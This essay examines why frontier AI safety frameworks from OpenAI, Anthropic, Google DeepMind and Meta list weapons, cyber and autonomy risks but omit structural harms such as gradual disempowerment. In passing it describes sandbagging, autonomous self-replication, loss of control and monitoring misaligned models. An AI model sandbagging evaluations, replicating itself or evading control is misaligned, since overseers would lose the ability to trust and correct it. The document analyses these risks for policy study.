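# The measurability explanation for the standard list of catastrophic AI risks

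## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and structural risks

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its most capable models for, and what it will do if a test comes back positive. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have signed up since. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organization that tests AI models and first proposed such policies.

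The companies wrote their frameworks separately, yet they mostly name the same dangers. Someone might use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks. Or the AI itself might act, or improve itself, beyond human control, a category usually called autonomy. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and a California law, SB 53, cover mostly the same dangers. Harms that build up slowly across a whole society, such as workers losing their bargaining power or governments ceasing to need their citizens' cooperation, get little attention.

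The measurability explanation for this pattern is that a risk gets onto the standard list when somebody can tie it to a model ability that a laboratory can test, and that slow, society-wide risks don't meet this condition. OpenAI's framework provides some direct support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a danger as relevant only if it meets five criteria, one of which is measurability. Rival explanations attribute the pattern to the severity of the listed harms or to the priorities of the people who drew up the early lists.

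### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic uses the term "Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", and OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical". All three companies apply the same basic rule: if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place before going further.

To set a capability threshold, the developer starts with a threat model, which describes how a model's ability could lead to a specific harm, including who would act and how. In a passage that METR quotes, Google DeepMind says it looks for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets its threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm along them.

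In biology, a model reaches the High threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help counts only if it goes beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Researchers use the term uplift for this difference between how well a person does at a harmful task with the model and with other available tools. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole cycle of engineering and synthesizing a biological agent without human intervention. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, even if it does not plan to release the model.

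Developers cannot test for a catastrophe itself, so they test for proxies. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, defines unusually specific proxies for hacking risk. Testers begin with simple "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a single, barely defended target to find a hidden string of text. If the model's chance of success within ten attempts is below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower and can stop there. If it reaches 75% in any category, the model gets a provisional rating of high, and Meta holds back deployment until testers have tried it on a more realistic target, such as a corporate-scale network with standard defenses. If the model compromises one such network from end to end without triggering an alert, the high rating can stand, and Meta will deploy the model only with safeguards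 that reduce the risk to moderate.

These rules sometimes constrain what companies do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, citing that evidence and a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

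Elsewhere, the "then" half of the rule has become looser. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, keeps thresholds but separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to unilaterally. Meta changed its response to the critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The "if" half has weakened less, though it was never universal. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

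Regulators have adopted the format as well. SB 53 obliges large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In the EU, developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must define risk tiers for every systemic risk they identify. According to the text that METR reproduces, the tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities. Signatories may add other metrics but may not use them instead of capabilities. A company that wanted to treat a slow societal harm, such as the decay of democratic participation, as a systemic risk under the Code would therefore have to name the model ability that marks each tier, and it is far from obvious what that ability would be.

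### The standard list in 2026

Three of the four companies in the table below revised their frameworks in 2026. OpenAI still uses its April 2025 version, though it announced in August that it would develop the framework further. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, and a newsletter article, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the framework's categories. The last row shows how many of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include each category.

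| Source | CBRN weapons | Cyber offense | Autonomy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | No threshold | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated R&D | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | All four | Yes | Machine learning R&D; misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
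| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological | Yes, including large-scale fraud | Loss of control | None with a threshold |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | All four | Yes | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
| California SB 53, 2025 | All four | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Evading the control of developer or user | Serious crimes by an AI without meaningful human oversight |
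| Count in METR, December 2025 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 | Manipulation: 2 of 12 |

Since then, Meta has added loss of control and Anthropic has dropped cyber operations. Those two changes alone would bring the counts for cyber and autonomy to nine each. Anthropic still has legal duties on cyberattacks, and it handles requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents. OpenAI has also written a separate framework for the two sets of rules. According to OpenAI (2026), this framework covers cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI therefore addresses manipulation for regulators but leaves it off its own list of three. The Code includes manipulation in keeping with the AI Act, which already bans some manipulative uses of AI.

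Most companies' frameworks do not cover all four categories in "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Only six of the twelve frameworks in METR's table extended to radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic, whose framework was one of the six, has since narrowed its thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. Meta says it leaves out nuclear weapons because the main obstacle to building one is obtaining the material, and a model that supplies expert knowledge does not remove that obstacle.

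Autonomy is the most loosely defined of the three categories. Anthropic uses it to cover two different things, sabotage by AI systems that people heavily rely on and the automation of research. Meta defines loss of control in terms of failed safeguards, such as a developer losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or monitor it afterwards. Counting eight or nine frameworks as "covering autonomy" therefore overstates how much the companies agree.

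Two frameworks include harms outside the standard list. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, listed malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Nvidia, the chipmaker, put unlawful discrimination at scale next to the standard risks. These examples show that companies can use safety frameworks to address more than weapons and runaway AI.

None of these documents sets a threshold for harm that no single model or user causes. Meta comes closest. It describes a gradual loss of human oversight as society relies more on AI, people's skills decline and intervention becomes impractical. Meta considers this outcome possibly catastrophic but cannot yet assess it properly, and it sets no threshold for it. It also notes elsewhere that harms which unfold gradually may fall outside the framework altogether.

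### Structural risk

The usual name for this missing kind of harm, structural risk, comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 Lawfare essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. They observed that most discussion of AI risk sorts harms into misuse, where a person uses AI to do damage, and accidents, where an AI system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. In both cases, an investigator can identify a person or machine near the end of the causal chain that could have prevented the harm by behaving differently.

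A structural risk has no single culprit. The harm arises from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, and changing one actor or one system would not have prevented it. In one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples, AI undermines nuclear deterrence by making it much easier to locate an enemy's hidden missiles. The software works as its designers intended, and no terrorist has stolen it. But a state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike now has a reason to use them early in a crisis, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to act even earlier. This makes the world more dangerous even if both governments are cautious and competent.

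A developer can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse certain requests, and can reduce accidents by making the model more reliable. Neither measure does much to reduce the risk between the two nuclear powers. If one company declined to build the missile-finding software, another could sell it instead.

In its safety framework, Anthropic gives a structural reason for retreating from unconditional commitments. It argues that the overall risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument also shows that the three kinds of risk differ in where one looks for a cause and can overlap. If a model escapes control because its developer was racing a competitor, the escape can be classed as an accident, based on the model's behavior, or as a structural failure, based on the race that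 led to it. The standard list includes loss of control but barely covers competition between developers.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is probably the most ambitious account of a structural risk. It describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually replaces their participation. This could happen without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone.

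Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why large institutions now serve ordinary people as well as they do. Besides voting and consumer choice, they stress a less visible reason, which is that the institutions cannot run without people. This dependence gives institutions a reason to serve people even when those in charge have no goodwill. Firms need workers, so they have to pay them, and because workers spend their wages, other firms have an interest in making what workers want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats them badly enough invites strikes and tax evasion, and its troops may eventually refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture depends on people too, since a custom or belief that nobody passes on dies out.

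If AI takes over the work, wages shrink as a share of income, and human demand steers less of what the economy produces. A state that draws its revenue from automated firms, and staffs its offices and security forces with machines, can neglect its citizens with few consequences for itself. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because rulers who live off oil revenue have less need of taxpayers' consent. If AI systems also write much of what people read and provide much of their company, ideas can spread without having to benefit the people they reach. Each handover makes sense to whoever decides on it. For example, a firm that keeps people in jobs AI does better and more cheaply loses business to competitors that automate.

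Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one part of society, they can also lose the means of recovering it through the others. Voters might try to tax automated firms and share out the proceeds, but those who profit from automation can use the money to lobby against the tax. A government afraid of falling behind its rivals has its own reasons to let automation proceed, and it can use schools and media to win the public over. A public that has grown used to AI judgment, and perhaps attached to AI companions, may see little to object to. The loss of influence could therefore be permanent.

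The argument depends heavily on AI replacing workers. It requires AI that can take over most human roles at a competitive price, and institutions that allow it to. If AI mostly makes workers more productive, institutions still need them, and the existing tie between institutions and workers remains.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the gradual scenarios assume far too much passivity. It responds to Kulveit and colleagues and to Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has described how many lesser AI harms could accumulate until society's resilience gives way. Jedlička objects that feedback in both accounts only reinforces the danger. Society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how societies have usually responded to disruptive technology. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology as something that opens a door, leaving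 people to decide whether to walk through it.

Jedlička then lists the social mechanisms that the scenarios leave out. People act on their interpretation of events, as when depositors who believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. They organize, and others organize against them. Countries adopt a technology at different speeds and under different regimes. Some people grow attached to a new technology, while others resist it because they feel it is being forced on them. Jedlička argues that these mechanisms may make the path branch, reverse or jump. The largest disruption might even come before the technology does, caused only by the expectation of it. This is the "social singularity" of the title.

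This is a fair objection to the idea of a steady slide, but it does less to undermine the mechanism behind it. General strikes work because employers need workers, and mutinies work because rulers need soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Jedlička's historical cases, which the paper itself treats as mainly heuristic, come from times when factories and armies still depended on people. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Jedlička's branching futures look more plausible than a steady slide if people resist while institutions still depend on them, but people who resist later may have little left to withhold. Early resistance is not much comfort either, because a bitter social conflict over AI would itself be a structural harm.

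### Why the list and whether it could be longer

The measurability explanation is the historical claim that testability determined which risks people in companies and governments put on the lists they wrote between 2023 and 2026. Evidence for or against it includes their stated reasons and the order in which the tests and the risk categories appeared. The claim could be true for some risks, such as cyberattacks, but false for others, such as loss of control.

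Whether structural risks could have thresholds at all is a conceptual question that even complete records of AI companies' internal discussions could not settle. A capability evaluation measures what one model can do. Gradual disempowerment depends on how many firms deploy such models, in which jobs, and under what laws, so the same model might do no harm in one country and a great deal in another. This is a serious problem for any threshold based only on a model's abilities, but less clearly one for a system-level threshold, which would be triggered by the measured state of a society or market. Researchers have proposed quantities that such a threshold might use, including labor's share of national income.

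Anthropic already has something close to a system-level trigger. It will consider its threshold for automated research crossed under either of two conditions. The first is that its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. The second is that AI progress runs, or seems about to run, at double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Testers cannot measure the pace of progress by examining a model. Anthropic rewrote this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

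Even if the people who drafted the lists left structural risks out because nobody had a test for them, someone may yet build better tests. It is also possible that there might be no workable threshold for structural risks, but that they were left out for a more mundane reason, such as a company's view that the labor market is not its responsibility. The right policy depends on whether better tests are possible. If they are, governments can fund them and add structural risks to the lists later. If the nature of the harms rules them out, waiting for a threshold would be a mistake, and governments would have to use taxation or competition law without one.

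## The case that measurability decided the list

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and for any tendency to use them harmfully. They also explained why they left structural risks aside. The 21 authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they wrote in the same year that Anthropic published the first safety framework.

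Shevlane and colleagues defined extreme risks broadly. A harm could qualify if it caused, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or if it disrupted the social and political order. One of their examples of disruption, "the widespread disempowerment of publics, governments, and other human-led organisations", is close to what Kulveit and colleagues later called gradual disempowerment. Yet Shevlane and colleagues put structural risks out of scope. They called these risks important, but wrote that model evaluation "sheds less light" on them because the risks depend so heavily on factors outside the model.

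The paper left out structural risk deliberately. It cites the essay that separated structural risk from misuse and accidents, and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both. The paper also left out harms from models that do important jobs incompetently, because its authors thought existing kinds of test would work best for those. Both choices were based on what a new kind of test could contribute, regardless of the size of the harm.

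On its own, this is weak evidence about company policy, because a paper about a tool can reasonably cover only the problems the tool helps with. The measurability explanation also requires that companies built their policies around the tool and so inherited its limits. Shevlane and colleagues did recommend building policy that way. In their blueprint, evaluation results inform decisions about whether to continue training or release the model, what to tell outsiders and how tightly to guard the system. A risk that evaluations cannot detect has no obvious way to affect those decisions.

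The tests are limited partly by a shortcut that makes them practical. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned (pursues goals its developers did not intend). Testers can then find out what the model could do if misused without predicting who would misuse it. This shortcut doesn't work for gradual disempowerment, which has no single bad user to assume.

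### Why an if-then rule needs a test

An if-then rule needs a condition that some models meet and others don't, and that staff can check before release. Suppose a company commits to adding extra safeguards before it releases a model if that model would weaken citizens' hold over their government. If nobody can determine whether a particular model would do this, the company must apply the safeguards to every model or to none.

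That condition does not have to be a capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares several alternatives. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The simplest alternative is a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can work this out early, and the EU's AI Act sets such a threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which it treats general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because an efficient small model may have harmful abilities that a larger one lacks. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter.

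A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Aviation regulators can set such limits because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little historical data, face new kinds of failure, and would have to model how the technology interacts with society.

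Capability thresholds are a compromise. The Frontier Model Forum considers them closer to the potential harm than compute thresholds and easier to measure than risk thresholds, and reports that safety frameworks use them more than any other type. Koessler and colleagues at GovAI consider risk thresholds more principled, but for now they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates became more reliable.

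These arguments are good evidence that measurability determined the form of the thresholds, and the form favors some risks over others. A capability threshold can cover only harms that someone can trace to a particular ability, whereas a risk threshold could in principle cover a slow societal harm, because it applies however the harm comes about. Structural risks depend mostly on how people use a system after its release and how that use changes its effect on society, and the Forum acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss both.

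The Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds, citing Meta. The developer starts with an intolerable outcome, writes scenarios in which someone misuses a model to cause it, and tests whether the model would uniquely enable those scenarios. The scenarios still require a person who misuses a model, although starting from outcomes may seem to leave more room for societal harms.

### From threat to safeguard in biology

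OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons shows how much work it takes to define a testable condition. The threat model covers terrorist groups and other non-state attackers who use known biological or chemical agents. OpenAI fears that such attacks could become more likely and more frequent if a model makes up for the attackers' lack of expertise. It therefore set the threshold at help to novices beyond what the tools of 2021 gave them.

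The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives a reason to compare new models with a baseline from a fixed year. If testers compared each new model with whatever was already available, the baseline would keep rising, and every model might look like a small step even as the absolute danger grew. But a fixed baseline may become too rigid as the world changes, and the Forum regards the right choice as an open question.

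To test for the capability, OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts write tests of whether the model can supply critical information at each stage, including how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. Testers also check whether it can use tools directly, for example to order materials over the internet. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. They run it on its highest settings with the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to make the same model more capable.

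For each automated test, OpenAI decides in advance what level of performance would suggest that a model may have reached the capability threshold. It calls these levels "indicative thresholds" and gives no figures for them in the framework. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model or a study in a real laboratory.

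OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed the threshold when it could not rule out the capability. Its early warning about Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), likewise said that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability.

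The later tests of Astra show why OpenAI doesn't rely on benchmark scores alone. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen test material in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI based its finding that Astra was Critical on the whole investigation.

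Once a model reaches the High level in biology, OpenAI must meet its High standard for security while developing the model and its High standard for protection against misuse before releasing it to outsiders. It can meet the misuse standard by showing, for instance, that users cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the protections are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

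Other companies have settled on much the same biological threshold. The Frontier Model Forum compared six members' frameworks in May 2025 and found slight variations on one core question, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend, while Google DeepMind specified a "low-resourced actor" and a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties.

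The Forum acknowledges that much is still left to judgment. Companies must decide for themselves what counts as "significant" help. A single evaluation is unlikely to show unequivocally that a model has crossed the threshold, and in 2025 it was still unclear which combination of evidence would. A novice who gets excellent information from a model may still lack a laboratory or dangerous materials. Biological risk is therefore measurable only in a fairly modest sense. Experts can identify the difficult steps, write tests for them and argue about the results, and uplift studies can check whether people do better with the model's help.

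For gradual disempowerment, nobody has got even that far. Kulveit and colleagues provide something like a threat model, but it is hard to pick which capability to test. The ability to do most jobs cheaply is an obvious candidate, and testers could measure it. But because a model's effect varies so much between countries, a high score would show that the danger had become possible, but not how close it was.

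### OpenAI's five criteria

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote measurability into its rules for deciding which risks to track. Its framework now has "Tracked Categories", for which it sets thresholds and tests models. According to OpenAI, a capability belongs there if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
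- Measurable: OpenAI can "construct or adopt capability evaluations" for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that kind of attacker.
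- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

"Measurable" has an unusually narrow meaning here. OpenAI requires a capability evaluation, and the capability must closely track the potential for harm. Governments measure unemployment and labor's share of national income, but neither figure tests a model. The definition is broader in another respect, because the word "construct" allows OpenAI to track a risk before a test exists, provided that it can build one. OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a higher standard, in which the tracked categories are established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

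The criteria are the most direct support for the measurability explanation in any company's framework, but they don't isolate the effect of measurability, because a risk must meet all five. Gradual disempowerment might well count as irremediable, since Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could be permanent, and it would probably count as net new. But OpenAI defines severity by deaths, injuries and economic damage, not by loss of political influence. A person applying the criteria could therefore reject gradual disempowerment on severity without considering whether it can be measured.

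OpenAI published a beta version of the framework, with its own tracked categories, in December 2023 and added the criteria sixteen months later, so they could be a later justification for choices the company had made for other reasons. The criteria are therefore better evidence about the 2025 revision than about the original list. Still, testing was central from the beginning. The first of the beta's five elements was to track the level of catastrophic risk through evaluations, which OpenAI promised to keep building and improving.

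In that revision, OpenAI also created "Research Categories" for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria. Some need more research before OpenAI can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could undermine its safeguards, such as sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. The other four are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these areas and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible, but it sets no High or Critical thresholds for them.

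Two of these categories came from splitting up an older one, "Model Autonomy". OpenAI kept self-improvement on the tracked list, calling it a distinct risk that was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It moved long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, to the research list, along with autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources. OpenAI said the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough. Testers who don't know how a harm would come about can hardly tell which abilities to test, although an immature threat model is not quite the same as a missing test.

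The research list is also a problem for the measurability explanation. OpenAI created it partly for severe risks that it could not yet measure. If the lack of a test were the only reason to leave out structural risks, they would naturally have gone on the research list, but none of its five entries is a structural risk. Something else must have kept them off, perhaps the definition of severity or a belief that governments should handle such problems. The list also covers only capabilities of models, so a harm that no particular capability produces would have been hard to include.

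The further changes to the framework that OpenAI promised in August 2026 concern safeguards during training and deployment, not the criteria for choosing risks.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk

In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk from the tracked list to the research list. This is probably the best single case for the measurability explanation, because nuclear weapons would be among the last things to leave the tracked list if severity alone decided what was on it.

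According to OpenAI, basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but the information and expertise needed to make a working weapon are extensive and secret. A builder also faces physical barriers, including access to fissile material, specialized equipment and ballistics. OpenAI concluded that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context" because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment.

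Secrecy makes nuclear risks harder to test. Someone writing a biology test can ask a biologist which laboratory steps usually go wrong and what a correct answer looks like, but people with the equivalent nuclear knowledge may not be allowed to share it with an AI company. Without that knowledge, a tester might ask the wrong questions or fail to recognize a dangerous answer. OpenAI does test whether its models refuse to help with weapons, but those tests don't measure how much a model could help someone who got past the refusals.

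OpenAI still considered the danger significant after the move. It promised to prioritize research on nuclear risks, which it said were likely to be more severe, and to consult US national security officials about how to assess them. If a model showed a worrying ability, OpenAI planned to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the government.

However, the physical barriers would matter even if every secret were public. OpenAI could have judged, as Meta did, that a model adds little to the danger because it cannot supply the material, which is a judgment about plausibility. OpenAI's explanation combines the physical and legal obstacles, so it is impossible to tell how much each one influenced the decision. Google DeepMind includes all four kinds of CBRN weapon in its framework, so the secrecy of nuclear information does not automatically keep the risk off a company's list.

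OpenAI's 2026 framework for regulators shows that a risk can be listed without having a threshold. OpenAI includes nuclear and radiological weapons, as the rules require, but repeats the point about classified information, and its capability tiers describe biological and chemical threats without specifying any nuclear ability. Harmful manipulation has a heading but no defined tiers. OpenAI suggests that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release.

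In these two cases, regulation put a risk on the list without giving the company a way to test for it. That counts against the idea that a risk must be testable to get onto any list, but it supports the narrower claim that a company without a usable test will struggle to turn a listed risk into a threshold.

### What the explanation predicts

If people put risks on the list because they could test for them, each category should have had a working evaluation, or at least a credible design for one, before it appeared in a framework. Evidence that companies named a danger and only then began looking for a way to measure it would count against the explanation. OpenAI's word "construct" could let the explanation survive such evidence, since a company can always say it expected to be able to build a test. A fair check therefore has to rely on tests and proposals that outsiders can date.

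The explanation also predicts that, among risks of comparable severity, those with a good test are more likely to be on the list. Severity has to be comparable because many things that are easy to measure are nowhere near catastrophic. A severe risk that companies could test for but left out would be a counterexample. Persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its tracked list in 2025, is an obvious candidate.

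Finally, if measurability decided the list, untestable risks should be missing from it, or should lose their thresholds when a company admits that it cannot test for them. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear risk fits, although the physical barriers could explain it too. The two explanations predict different outcomes if the US government were to give AI companies reliable classified tests of nuclear capability. OpenAI should then put nuclear risk back on its tracked list if it dropped the risk mainly because secrecy prevented testing, but the tests would make little difference if the main reason was the difficulty of getting fissile material.

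## The case that other reasons decided the list

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum each explained why they concentrate on a few extreme risks. None of them made measurability an explicit condition. The Google DeepMind researchers asked what a developer can do about a risk, while Meta and the Forum asked how severe, new and sudden the harm would be. Another explanation is that security agencies dealt with weapons and hacking long before anyone tested a language model for these risks.

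### What a developer can do about a risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper lists four sources of harm: misuse, misalignment, mistakes (where the AI does not know that its actions will cause harm) and structural risks. The plan covers only misuse and misalignment.

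Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because each often needs its own approach and because these risks are "much harder for an AI developer to address". The remedy is often a new norm or institution, which a company cannot build into a model. They do not mention measurement in their statement of scope.

Shah and colleagues also leave out mistakes, even though mistakes are relatively easy to test for. In their example, an AI running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. They expect testing and other standard engineering practices to prevent most such failures, so they consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Good tests were therefore a reason to leave this risk out. This shows that people at a leading developer chose their priorities by asking what work remained,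 and not only what they could measure. It doesn't refute the measurability explanation, since a research plan can reasonably skip problems that engineers already know how to handle.

Allan Dafoe co-wrote both the 2025 paper and the one by Shevlane and colleagues. The paper by Shevlane and colleagues set structural risks aside because evaluations reveal less about them, while the 2025 paper did so because developers can do less about them. Both reasons may be true, but better evaluations would address only the first.

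An if-then rule needs a workable response as well as a workable test. Suppose economists devised a reliable test of how many jobs a new model would eliminate. A developer whose model scored badly could delay the release or turn away some customers, but a competitor could sell those customers much the same service. For biological risks, a developer has more useful options, such as making the model refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and protecting it from theft.

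Even for biological weapons, one company's control is limited. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI therefore accepts that other companies can undermine its safeguards against biological weapons, and it tracks the risk anyway. Developer control is a matter of degree, and a company could choose how much control to require before it tracks a risk.

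OpenAI gave a similar reason when it dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025. It argued that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and pointed to its support for state laws on labeling the origin of AI-generated content. It also said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, but it did not say that it lacked a test.

If developer control decided the list, structural risks should stay off it even after someone invents a good test for them. The measurability explanation predicts that they would then have a fair chance of being added. The two explanations also differ over risks that developers can reduce but not measure well. Shah and colleagues would treat a possibly misaligned model much as a security team treats an untrusted employee, by restricting its access and monitoring its actions. A developer can take these precautions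 without first measuring how misaligned the model is, so developer control readily explains why companies pay attention to loss of control.

The explanation accounts less well for why companies do so little about structural risks within these policies. A developer controls whom it sells to and what it publishes about how customers use its models. Shah and colleagues expect some of their technical work to help. For example, if developers learn to align a model to any target they choose, governments could require models to follow rules too vague to write as code. That structural risks are "harder to address" is a good reason for a developer not to take sole responsibility for them, but a less convincing reason to have no threshold for warning a government.

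### Severe, new and sudden harms

Meta (2025) set four conditions for including a risk in its first safety framework, published that February. The risk had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new and either instantaneous or irremediable. Two months later, OpenAI published its five criteria and credited Meta's framework as an influence. Four of the five closely match Meta's, and the one OpenAI added is that the risk must be "measurable".

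Meta had considered testing, however. To count as plausible, a risk needed a causal pathway and at least one "simulatable" threat scenario along it. OpenAI's version of "plausible" requires only the pathway. OpenAI may therefore have taken a less visible requirement from Meta's framework and made it a separate criterion.

Simulating a scenario is still easier than measuring a capability. Experts can act out an attack with a model's help and argue afterwards about how much the model contributed. Meta relied on this kind of judgment, and senior managers made the final assessment with advice from experts. Meta listed biological and chemical weapons, and its 2025 thresholds depended on uplift, but it acknowledged in a footnote that the science of evaluation could not provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift".

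The industry's survey of the frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), gives a similar set of conditions, and measurability is not among them. According to the Forum, frameworks are most useful when a model adds to the danger from existing tools, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible.

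The Forum justifies the last condition by arguing that sudden harms give little warning. A company that waits for evidence of a biological attack will act too late, so it must decide in advance what to do. Shah and colleagues likewise limit their plan to severe risks because such harms are too serious to observe before choosing how to prevent them. When Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework that September, it said it had designed the framework to address risks "in proportion to their severity". On this view, safety frameworks are emergency plans, and slower harms should be handled through ordinary regulation and politics because there is time to learn from experience.

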